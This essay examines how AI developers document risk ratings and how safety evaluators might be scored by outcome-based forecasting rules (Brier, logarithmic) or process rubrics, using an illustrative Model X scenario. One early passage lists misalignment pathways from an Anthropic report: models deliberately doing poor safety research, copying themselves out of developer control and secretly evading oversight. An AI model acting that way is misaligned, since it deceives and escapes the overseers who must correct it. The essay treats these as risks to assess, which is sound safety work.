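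Such words let a reader see which risks Anthropic considers greater and whether a rating has changed. In its second report, in August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low", as *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, pointed out. Anthropic was admitting that the risk had grown, but a reader can't tell whether it thought the risk had doubled or grown fiftyfold. And no later event short of catastrophe could show that "very low but not negligible" had been wrong.

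Ratings such as "low" and "very low" are also easy to mix up. Directly below its February table, Anthropic described the risks as "low" for every category, including those it had just rated "very low". The August commentary described automated research as staying at "low", although the February table had it at "very low". In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its report on Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, which had put alignment risk at "low" where the main text had "very low". It published the correction with a date, which is good practice, but someone would probably have noticed a gap between "2%" and "0.2%" sooner.

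Written reasons can make up for some of this. In February, Anthropic listed real-time classifiers, which are automated filters that screen conversations, among its protections against chemical and biological misuse. It later found a gap in the classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and in August it retroactively revised its rating for known weapons. Because the written case included the classifiers, a reader can see which part of it had failed.

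The August report models misalignment risk more formally. Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, such as models deliberately doing poor safety research or copying themselves out of the company's control. It separates misalignment it already knows about from kinds it may have missed. It then breaks the expected harm from each into factors, which are roughly how likely the problem is, how much damage it would do and how likely the safeguards are to fail. Numbered claims support most of the ratings.

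This makes the argument much easier to challenge, which is an advantage. Several of the claims depend on the first, which is that models are unlikely to be able to secretly evade Anthropic's oversight. If a researcher catches a model doing so, every rating that relied on that claim needs to be reviewed.

The factors are still expressed in words, though, so readers have to guess at numbers before they can multiply them. Suppose a disaster requires three independent failures, each with a "low" chance. A reader who takes "low" to mean 10% will put the chance of disaster at one in a thousand, while a reader who takes it to mean 1% will get one in a million.

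A fair objection to replacing the words with numbers is that "0.3%" would look like a measurement when it was a guess, since nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. Managers might then rely on it more than they would on "very low", and evaluators might spend their time defending the exact figure.

I̶t̶ is a good reason to use ranges.

A developer could also keep its familiar words and publish a key to them, in which, for instance, "very low" means under 1% and "low" means 1% to 10%. An evaluator who can't narrow the chance further than 2% to 40% should write that range, so that the decision-maker can see that the team doesn't know. Numbers are easier to defend for some claims than for others. People can find out within a year or so whether Model X would help novices in a trial, but they can't do the same for the chance that it contributes to a global catastrophe.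 For that claim, a careful argument in words may be the best anyone can do.

### What developers already have to record

OpenAI has committed to two of the fields. Under its Frontier Governance Framework, it documents why a model's risks are acceptable, including the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. It also sets threshold test scores in advance, though it bases its final determination on a holistic judgement of all the evidence.

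The duty to write down conditions could have helped with the cyber judgement on Model X. Tomás Rivera would have had to write something like "this holds as long as nobody gives the model more than 2 million tokens", and anyone who knew how cheap tokens were would have objected. OpenAI also estimates the probability and severity of harm for several kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, but the Framework doesn't explicitly require anyone to record that probability as a figure or to note dissent.

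OpenAI's wording closely follows the EU Code of Practice. Before putting a model on the market, signatories must write a report that justifies accepting the model's risks, states their safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would fail, and describes how they reached the decision. They must also explain how they ran and scored their tests and how they elicited the model's abilities. For each relevant test, they must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, which let a reader see what the model did.

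Signatories must update the report if something seriously undermines the justification. The Code's examples include a serious incident, more computing resources for the model and better evaluation methods. Signatories must also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update includes a date and a list of changes. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a separate chapter requires signatories to keep technical documentation current and preserve it for at least ten years.

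The reports go to the EU's AI Office, normally by the day the model reaches the market and without redactions unless national security law requires them. An outside body then holds a dated copy that the developer can't quietly rewrite. But neither the Code's reporting rules nor OpenAI's Framework explicitly requires developers to record dissent.

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard with 28 criteria for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, and refined it with comments from 23 experts in government, companies and research. Under STREAM, developers should describe any notable disagreement and how they dealt with it, state what evidence would have overturned their conclusion, and report how long staff had to consider the results before release. If a detail is too sensitive to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body that vouches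 for it. The criteria cover only the reporting, so a report could meet all of them and still describe a poor evaluation.

Reed and colleagues used STREAM to grade reports from spring 2025 on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For 16 of the 23 criteria they summarised, at least one report partly met the criterion, so the companies could have improved a good deal by copying one another. None met the other seven, which included giving full details of elicitation and stating which results would have changed the conclusion. *Audit Cards* (2025), a review of evaluation reports, found that most omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

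Anthropic has voluntarily published some disagreement. It released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) with two reviews, one by colleagues within the company and one by the independent evaluation group METR, so readers can see what the critics thought at the time.

### The complaint that reports do not support their conclusions

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. He mainly argued that companies reported test results and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

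OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It reported results from four biology tests for o3. The model did well on the first and matched or beat human experts on the other three, but OpenAI didn't explain why these results fell short of its threshold. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one of these.

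Anthropic gave thresholds for many of its tests but mostly didn't explain what they meant or which ones its conclusion about Claude Sonnet 4 depended on. On one set of simulated networks, it reported only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model. When writing about Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic had said that a set of biology tests was saturated, meaning that models scored too well for the tests to rule out danger any longer. For Claude 4, it reported that its models were below the threshold on those tests and didn't mention that it had called the tests saturated. A decision record would have made the earlier judgement harder to leave out, because whoever wrote the new one would have had it in front of them.

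The critique's other charge was weak elicitation. Outside researchers repeated some of Meta's cyber tests with better methods, and on one set the model's score rose from 5% to 100%. The model still lacked dangerous cyber abilities, so Meta's conclusion was correct, but its evidence didn't support it. Google DeepMind once reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72.

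Stein-Perlman accepted that some of these choices might be better justified than the published summaries suggested. Reed and colleagues also saw good reasons for developers to weigh their evidence as a whole instead of binding themselves to fixed scores. But they still wanted companies to publish a set of results that would indicate a higher risk, which the companies could revise as the science improved.

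The 2026 reports partly address this. Anthropic now explains its reasoning at length, and in February it said it would consider serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely did important technical work with very little human oversight. It judged Mythos 5 to be below its threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but called this much less clear than for earlier models and thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This comes much closer to meeting the critique than a bare statement that a model was below the threshold.

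Other parts have become harder to answer. By August, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated, according to the commentary on its report. Once tests saturate, no score on them can rule out danger, and the conclusion depends more on expert opinion, where probabilities and dissent are most informative.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) has some of the qualities of a good record. The company published this first announcement about Astra's cyber abilities the day after reaching its conclusion, and it named the policy it was applying and the kinds of evidence it had used. But its phrase "cannot rule out" could describe a 5% chance or a 90% chance, which might call for quite different precautions.

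## Scoring evaluators by outcomes

If an evaluator assigns a 5% probability to a testable claim, the developer can score that estimate once the outcome is known. For the rarest and most serious risks, though, it could take decades of scores to tell a good evaluator from a poor one.

### Why grade the answer

The best argument for outcome-based scoring is that it rewards correct judgements, which are what the developer needs. Hana Sato could follow every instruction in the manual when judging whether Model X would help novices, and the novices could still do far better than Sato predicted. A reviewer who checked only whether Sato had followed the manual would approve the work. Outcome-based scoring would give it a poor score however thorough the paperwork, and Sato would have to learn more about the model to improve that score.

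Scoring by outcome also leaves people free to find methods that nobody would have thought to require. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence community, paid five university groups to forecast world events. The groups could use any mix of strategies, according to *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, and accuracy alone decided the winner. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe how their own group, the Good Judgment Project, won. Training people to avoid common biases improved accuracy by about 10%, as did having them work in teams or prediction markets. A formula that averaged the forecasts and then pushed the result towards 0% or 100% improved accuracy by another 35% over a simple average.

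A dated probability also removes some familiar excuses. Tetlock and colleagues pointed out that forecasters in trouble tend to argue that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. Some forecasters don't welcome losing these defences. Tetlock had to promise anonymity to get wary professionals to take part in an earlier study of 284 political experts, and an evaluator named on a decision record doesn't have that protection.

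### Two formulas that reward honesty

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed the score that most forecasting tournaments use. The score is the squared difference between the probability the evaluator gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Sato gave a 5% chance that Model X crosses the biological threshold, and Luis Ortega gave 20%. If a full trial finds that it does, Sato scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 and Ortega scores 0.64. If it doesn't, Sato scores 0.0025 and Ortega scores 0.04. Brier added the squared errors for "happens" and "doesn't happen", so published scores are often twice as large as these.

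Brier worried that forecasters would end up "playing the system", choosing whatever forecast earned the best grade over the one they believed. A proper scoring rule prevents this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, which came out in a statistics journal in 2007, call a rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true belief. It is strictly proper if any other statement does worse. The Brier score passes the stricter test, and the proof is short. Suppose an evaluator believes the probability is q but reports p. The expected score is

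q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The evaluator's report doesn't affect the last term. The term (p − q)² is zero if the report matches the belief and positive otherwise, so an honest report gives the lowest expected score.

Using the plain distance between forecast and outcome, without squaring it, would fail this test. Sato, who believes 5%, would expect a penalty of 0.095 for reporting 5% and only 0.05 for reporting 0%. Anyone who thought a crossing less likely than not would do best to report 0%, so the developer would lose the small probabilities it most needs to know. Counting how often an evaluator was on the right side of 50% doesn't penalize honest forecasts, but it gives forecasts of 1% and 49% the same score.

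The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the evaluator gave to what happened. If Model X crosses, Sato's penalty is −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, and Ortega's is about 1.6. The two formulas differ most at the extremes. An evaluator who gave one chance in a thousand to an event that then happened gets a Brier score of 0.998, and one who gave it one in ten thousand gets 0.9998, which is almost the same. Their logarithmic penalties are 6.9 and 9.2. If the evaluator gave the event a probability of zero, the penalty is infinite. That severity suits catastrophic risks, but it also means that one careless zero outweighs any number of good forecasts.

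Both scores reward two separate skills, calibration and discrimination. An evaluator is well calibrated if events they call 5% likely happen about 5% of the time. Brier checked 85 rain forecasts and found that it rained only about half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the cases that turn out to be real. In another of Brier's examples, it rained on three of ten occasions, so someone who said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated. But they would have scored 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better, while the actual forecaster scored 0.19 because they could tell the wet periods from the dry ones.

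### A hundred judgements to tell 1% from 5%

Suppose that 1% of the models a developer tests cross a threshold. For every model, Evaluator A puts the probability of crossing it at 1%, while Evaluator B puts it at 5%. B's overestimate could easily lead the company to put expensive safeguards on models that don't need them.

B's expected Brier score is worse than A's by (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.0016 per judgement. On a single judgement, B does worse by 0.0024 when the model doesn't cross and better by 0.0776 when it does, so the gap has a standard deviation of about 0.008, five times its mean. The average gap over n judgements has a standard error of 0.008/√n. Statisticians commonly want a gap of at least two standard errors before they stop attributing it to luck, and this gap reaches that size when n is about 100.

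That calculation uses a bell curve for the average, which is a rough approximation for events this rare. A hundred judgements will include one crossing on average, and the result depends heavily on whether there are none, one or several.

| Crossings in 100 judgements | Chance of this | Better total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | A, by 0.24 |
| 1 | 37% | A, by 0.16 |
| 2 | 18% | A, by 0.08 |
| 3 | 6% | Neither |
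| 4 or more | 2% | B |

A scores better than B about 92% of the time. But in the 37% of cases with no crossing, an evaluator who had said 0% every time would have scored better than both. Exposing that evaluator with the Brier score takes about 1,600 judgements, because 0% and 1% are so close together. The logarithmic score would expose that evaluator at the first crossing, but separating A from B with it takes about 175 judgements.

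How long this takes depends on how often a developer releases models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compiled scores for 34 models that ten developers released between June 2024 and March 2026, or about two a year each. The list is selective, so the real rate is higher. At two models a year, with one judgement on each, 100 judgements take 50 years. If a developer releases six models a year and the same evaluator judges three thresholds for each, they take between five and six years. Few people stay in one job that long. The estimate also assumes that someone eventually learns whether each judgement was correct.

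A is also a less impressive evaluator than the score suggests. A is perfectly calibrated but gives every model the same probability, which is useless for deciding which one to hold back. Another evaluator, C, might give 50% to two models in every hundred, one of which typically crosses, and correctly give 0% to the rest. C's expected score is about half of A's, and C is clearly the better hire. But C's advantage depends on a handful of flagged models, so it takes about 1,000 judgements for the gap between their scores to reach two standard errors.

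### Missing and misleading outcomes

Even 100 judgements would be optimistic, because the outcomes of many are never observed. Suppose Daniel Osei, the chief executive, holds back every model that the evaluators rate at 20% or more, and the developer scores only the judgements about models it releases. Evaluators then risk a penalty on every model they clear, sometimes years later, but get no credit for a correct warning and no penalty for a false alarm. The scoring formula is still proper, but it no longer guarantees honesty, because evaluators can avoid being scored by giving a higher rating. An evaluator who believes the risk is 10% would expect a Brier score of 0.09 for saying so and no score at all for saying 20%.

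Part of the remedy is to score testable claims like Sato's, since the developer can run a trial with the safeguards off whether or not it releases the model. Full trials are too slow and expensive to run for every claim, so the developer could pick a few at random after the evaluators have recorded their probabilities, including some about models it held back.

A correct warning can also prevent the event it predicted. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median estimate of 46 experts was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The estimate rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and fell back to 0.4% if AI companies then made their safeguards harder to get round and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their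 customers and orders. An evaluator who persuaded everyone to take those precautions would have removed most of the danger, and the lack of an epidemic would then make the original 1.25% look slightly too high. To avoid this, the evaluator can give one probability with the precautions and one without, and the developer can score only the one for the course it took, which leaves the other permanently unscored.

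Successive models are often similar, and evaluators judge them with the same threat model and much the same tests. If Sato is wrong to ignore photographs for one model, Sato will probably be wrong about the next four as well. Suppose the judgements come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5 between results within a group. A standard correction divides the number of judgements by 1 + (4 × 0.5), or 3, so 100 judgements provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the 50-year wait becomes 150 years.

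The two kinds of error also do different amounts of harm, which the Brier score ignores. If a miss is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, Osei should add safeguards whenever the probability is above about 2%. He would then add them to every model if he followed B and to none if he followed A. If a miss is 200 times as bad, the threshold falls to about 0.5%. He would then add safeguards whichever evaluator he followed, and B's exaggeration would do no harm. Gneiting and Raftery explain that the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold from 0% to 100%. They also show how to build proper scoring rules that give some thresholds more weight than others.

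A cruder fix, multiplying the penalty by 50 whenever a model crossed the threshold, would backfire because an evaluator who believed the probability was 1% would do best to report 34%. It is simpler to ask the evaluator for an honest probability and let Osei weigh the consequences. The developer should also settle the scoring formula before any results arrive, since reviewers who know about a disaster tend to judge the people involved more harshly.

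### Questions with quicker answers

The developer can get more scores by also asking evaluators to predict things that it will learn within weeks or months. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly recommends tracking accuracy on milestones 6 to 24 months away for forecasts of highly general AI, where nobody can check the main prediction yet. The questions for Model X might look like this.

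| Question | Who settles it | What could spoil it |
|---|---|---|
| Will the government institute's trial find that Model X raises novices' success by 15 points or more? | The institute | Too few participants |
| Within 90 days of release, will hired attackers get Model X to answer 8 of 10 forbidden questions on a sealed list? | An outside security firm | Attackers who barely try, or a change to the safeguards |
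| Will the developer's next model score at least 60% on the troubleshooting test? | Staff outside the evaluation team | A new version of the test |

These questions need about as many answers as the rare ones. If the true chance of an event is 40% and an evaluator always says 60%, the evaluator's disadvantage reaches two standard errors after 96 answers, almost the same number as for A and B. But an evaluator could answer two such questions a week and have a meaningful record in a year.

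Some forecasts of outside tests have already proved badly wrong. Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to attempt laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, partly to find out whether models from mid-2025 would help. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would complete the three core tasks with only the internet and 27% with AI as well. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant.

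The virologists did worst, with median forecasts of 30% and 40%. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, came closest with 8% and 16%. There were only 17 virologists, so the ranking may be partly luck. Still, someone who judged the forecasters by credentials would probably have trusted the virologists most.

Other questions resolve very quickly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked people how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, on a test run by METR. The test measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert said 3.4 hours. When the survey opened, the longest METR had measured was 1.5 hours. Before it closed, METR had measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours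 and 6 minutes.

The easiest question to repeat is what the next model will score, but it needs careful wording. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) warns that new versions of a benchmark can change its scale, so the question has to specify the version and how staff will run it, including the token cap for Model X's successor. An evaluator with a good record of estimating models' harmful effects would also help a developer decide which models need a human trial. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes using results from past trials to estimate a new model's harmful effect from its benchmark scores, and running new trials only for spot checks and worrying forecasts.

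The developer must not be able to cancel a question. In one survey, 421 people, mostly early in their careers in AI, forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings during 2025. One of the four questions could not be scored because OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework that April, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* On the other three, the median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and all three ratings rose. The average Brier score of those forecasts is 0.2575, slightly worse than the 0.25 that forecasting 50% each time would give. Three related questions are far too few to show that the forecasters were bad, but they are close to the judgements that evaluation teams make.

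Someone other than the evaluators should choose the questions, because evaluators who choose their own can pick easy ones. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of questions reflect how predictable the events were as well as the forecaster's skill. A cyber specialist may therefore score worse than a biologist just because cyber results are harder to predict. Forecasting also gets easier as the outcome approaches, so the developer should compare forecasts made on the same day.

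### How far a good record carries

Forecasting tournaments provide good evidence that scores on short-term questions measure a real skill. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people on 199 world events over two years, and found that the same people tended to do well throughout. The Good Judgment Project put the top 2% of its forecasters into elite teams each year. Tetlock and colleagues report that these people did not soon fall back towards the average, contrary to the predictions of some experts who thought they had merely been lucky, though the elite label and stimulating teammates may have helped them.

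Even a modest record can be useful. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) followed 326 volunteers through 188 questions in a later IARPA tournament, and compared how well past performance and tests of traits such as intelligence predicted each person's future accuracy. Past performance was already the better predictor once 20 questions had resolved, though at that stage much of its value came from how often people had made and revised forecasts. Past accuracy became the best single predictor after about 40 questions. People's accuracy on the first 94 questions correlated moderately with their accuracy on the rest (0.36 to 0.40). A manager could use such a record to spot an evaluator who needs training, but shouldn't rank two colleagues on a small difference.

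These tournaments mostly asked about events within the next year. The most relevant evidence on catastrophes comes from a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters predicted both near-term developments and threats to humanity's survival. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on those questions and how worried they were about long-term risk, so their records couldn't show who was right about extinction.

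Individual forecasters in that tournament also failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would score very well at an AI developer until the first dangerous model appeared. A good record in geopolitics evidently didn't keep superforecasters from underestimating a fast-moving technology. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, but superforecasters had given this only a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

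Skill at predicting one kind of result may not extend to the next step in the same threat model. Most of the experts in the institute's biosecurity study thought that AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Yet forecasters greatly overestimated how much the models of mid-2025 would help novices in the lab. A forecaster who responded to the first error by expecting more from AI would have made the second error larger. Developers therefore need to score evaluators separately on test results, laboratory trials and safeguards.

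There is no record to score for the final step, from a laboratory trial to an actual attack. Parry and colleagues also asked their forecasters for the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range, and those who had best predicted the trial gave a median of 0.18%, close to the whole group's 0.3%. If Sato has done well on fifty questions about trials and test scores, Osei has good reason to trust Sato's next forecast of a trial, but still has to examine Sato's argument about the chance of an epidemic.

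## Scoring evaluators by process

Process-based scoring grades the evaluator's argument, so managers can use it even for judgements that no outcome will ever confirm or refute. It is worth using only if the habits it rewards lead to better judgements, and experiments on whether they do have produced conflicting results.

### A rubric with six criteria

US intelligence agencies face a similar problem. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) reproduces the standards that the Director of National Intelligence set for analysts in 2007. Analysts must describe how reliable their sources are, express their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and explain any change from earlier analysis. The standards also include accuracy, with the caveat that it is sometimes difficult to establish.

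A rubric for AI safety evaluators can work the same way. In the one below, a grader awards 0, 1 or 2 points for each criterion, with 1 for work that falls between the descriptions for 0 and 2. The last column shows the scores for Hana Sato's record on Model X and biological risk.

| Criterion | 2 points | 0 points | Sato's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat coverage | Tests cover the main ways an attacker could use the product, with reasons for any gap | The team ran whatever tests it had to hand | 1: a pilot covers the laboratory steps, but nobody tried photographs |
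| Elicitation effort | The team continued until more effort stopped raising the score, or showed that attackers could not go further | The team stopped at a default or a deadline and checked nothing | 1: nine days with search and software, but no extra training |
| Thresholds fixed beforehand | A dated threshold, older than the first result | The team chose the passing score after seeing results | 2: 15 points from the policy, and 50% on the troubleshooting test, set on 9 February |
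| Contrary evidence | The record gives the best case against the conclusion and answers it | The record omits contrary evidence that the team knew about | 1: it includes Luis Ortega's objection but no reply |
| Stated uncertainty | A probability or range, and how it follows from the evidence | "Low" | 1: 5%, with no derivation |
| Reproducibility | Another team could rerun the tests from the files | Another team would have to guess what happened | 1: it lists tools and staff time, but not the prompts or the model version |

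Sato gets 7 points out of 12, and the vague version of the same record gets none. Sato gave a probability of 5% but gets only one point for uncertainty, because the record doesn't explain how Sato got to that number from a score of 41% on the troubleshooting test. The 5% must rest mostly on that test, because the pilot was too small to support it. In the pilot, 2 of 12 novices succeeded in each group, and with groups that small the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, as large as the threshold itself. The pilot could easily have missed a rise that exceeds the threshold.

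Sato lost a point for the missing photographs under threat coverage only. If graders also deducted points for them under elicitation and contrary evidence, that one omission would largely determine the grade. A high total can also hide a fatal gap. Tomás Rivera's cyber judgement could earn 10 points with a 0 for elicitation, because Rivera never checked whether the model's score was still rising at 2 million tokens. Graders should return any judgement that gets a 0 for threat coverage or elicitation to the team, whatever its total.

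Graders need the test logs as well as the record, or they will end up grading how well the record is written. They should finish grading before anyone knows the outcome. Ingrid Holm shouldn't grade this record, because a low mark for contrary evidence would partly reflect on Holm's own challenge.

### Checking that two graders agree

If Sato's 7 would have been a 4 from a different grader, it tells managers little about Sato. To find out, the developer can have two people separately grade the same ten records, which gives 60 pairs of grades. Suppose they match in 45 pairs, or 75%. Some of those matches are luck. If each grader gives 0 points in 20% of cases, 1 point in 50% and 2 points in 30%, they would match by chance 0.2² + 0.5² + 0.3² = 38% of the time. A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

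κ = (0.75 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) = 0.60.

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) uses a scale on which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate agreement and 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial. It seems reasonable to want substantial agreement before the grades affect anyone's career.

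The raw percentage of matching scores can be misleading when graders are generous. If two graders each give 2 points in 90% of cases and 1 point in the rest, they will match 82% of the time by chance. A match rate of 85% therefore yields a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only 0.17.

Disagreements between graders also show which descriptions need rewriting. For example, one grader may accept any number as stated uncertainty while the other requires a derivation. The developer can then clarify the description and test it on new records.

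Two graders can also agree and both be wrong. Sharon and colleagues had two doctoral candidates in nursing rate the complexity of various experimental tasks. The two agreed closely (kappa = 0.88), but they put thinking up ideas for new products at the bottom of the scale, which many product designers would dispute. Graders who share a background may miss the same things, so at least one should come from outside the evaluation team.

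### Does having to justify a method improve judgement?

Early experiments favoured process. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) had people estimate probabilities about other people's attitudes. Patil and colleagues report that participants who expected to justify their method gave better-calibrated probabilities than those who expected to answer for their results. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance. But process accountability also led participants in the 1996 work to use irrelevant information more often, according to *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017).

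*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency* (Self, Mitchell and colleagues, 2015) reports that Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) found a similar pattern in job interviews. Participants watched 30 taped interviews and rated the answers. Their ratings matched supervisors' later views of job performance more closely when participants had to justify their procedure, and less closely when they expected their ratings to be compared with experts'.

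The advantage depended on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies. In the first, which also appears in de Langhe's doctoral dissertation, *Contingencies*, 131 undergraduates predicted how popular various mobile phones would be with elderly buyers. Each student made 120 predictions and learned the right answer after every one. Some expected to be interviewed about their strategy, while others expected to be scored on accuracy alone.

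The researchers also varied how a phone's features determined its popularity. For some students, colour, shape and number of buttons each added a fixed amount, while for others only the combination mattered. When the features added up, students who had to justify their strategy were more accurate by about 0.2 points on a scale from 0 to 8, and the typical error was about 1.4. When only the combination mattered, the typical error was about 2.4 and the kind of accountability made no detectable difference. Patil and colleagues describe the paper as showing that outcome accountability improved performance on such tasks, which is a stronger claim than this result supports.

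Students who had to justify their strategy reported thinking more systematically in both versions, but their performance improved only in the additive one. De Langhe's explanation is that people who expect to explain themselves look for a rule about each feature, which helps only if such rules exist. Some risks from AI models probably depend more on combinations of features, such as hacking skill together with independence.

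Hoffmann and colleagues found no benefit. In their first experiment, 144 people learned to judge how poisonous pictured bugs were, over 250 rounds with feedback. In 20 rounds, chosen at random, one group had to explain its judgement well enough for someone else to reproduce it. A second group broke its estimates into parts, and a third did neither. The groups were equally accurate, and the data were more than five times as likely if the instructions had no effect as if they had one. A second experiment also found no gain, though it used an additive task, where de Langhe's theory predicts one. Having to explain a judgement only made people less confident in it.

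These results conflict less than they appear to. De Langhe and colleagues compared process accountability with outcome accountability, while Hoffmann and colleagues paid everyone for accuracy and measured what having to justify their process added. In the earlier study, participants under process accountability may have done better partly because outcome accountability made the other group do worse.

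### A ten-month comparison

All these experiments were short, and the people who designed them knew the right answers. The Good Judgment Project ran a longer test in the final year of IARPA's forecasting tournament, from August 2014 to June 2015. After 90 minutes of training, its 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 world events. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to be scored on accuracy, on process, or on both equally.

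Half of the process score measured activity that had correlated with accuracy in the previous three years, such as how often people revised a forecast and how many sources they linked to. The other half came from fellow forecasters, about eleven on average, who rated each written explanation without seeing the forecast.

The accuracy group's averaged forecasts were the best, scoring 0.28 on Brier's doubled scale, where lower is better. The mixed group's scored 0.30 and the process group's 0.33. The gap between the accuracy and process groups widened during the season. It was smaller among individual forecasters, where the mixed group did about as well as the accuracy group. A comparison group with no accountability scored 0.41, but the researchers had recruited it separately, so differences in who joined may explain some of its worse score.

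The process group was better at persuading people. Readers changed their forecasts 10.6% of the time after seeing one of its explanations, compared with 9.9% for the mixed group and 8.2% for the accuracy group. Those changes improved the reader's forecast 85% of the time, and by about the same amount whichever group had written the explanation. Evaluation teams need to write persuasively, since Daniel Osei has to follow Sato's reasoning to act on it. But graders should be wary of rewarding persuasive writing as though it were accuracy.

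About three times a month, the accuracy group learned how its questions had turned out. Evaluators could get feedback that often on forecasts of test scores, but not on judgments of catastrophic risk. The tournament is therefore good evidence for outcome-based scoring when questions resolve quickly, but weak evidence for it otherwise.

Forecasters also had nothing to gain from a particular answer, unlike an AI developer that wants to release a model. Pitesa and Thau (2013), in *Masters of the universe*, ran three studies in which people invested other people's money. According to Self and colleagues, participants could make risky choices that were likely to earn them a profit at the owner's expense. Participants who expected to explain how they had decided felt less powerful, and so made fewer of these selfish choices than those who expected to explain the likely result.

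This is a good argument for process accountability wherever the decision-maker benefits from an all-clear, even if that accountability doesn't improve accuracy. The argument applies to Osei at least as much as to Sato.

### What task complexity changes

Sharon and colleagues combined nine experiments with 1,080 participants, including 422 from the forecasting tournament. They had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because the necessary means and standard deviations were missing. Overall, outcome accountability did better by 0.09 standard deviations, but this difference could be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.21 in its favour to 0.03 against).

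The results differed by complexity. Outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments classed as complex, while process accountability did better by 0.96 standard deviations in the three classed as simple. Safety evaluation is complex, so a manager might conclude that outcomes should count most.

That conclusion would be premature, because results varied widely even among the complex tasks, and chance explained less than a tenth of the variation. The split also depends on the complexity ratings, including the doubtful one for product ideas. Training, personal traits and the type of work might also matter, but Sharon and colleagues found only one experiment on each, so they couldn't test them.

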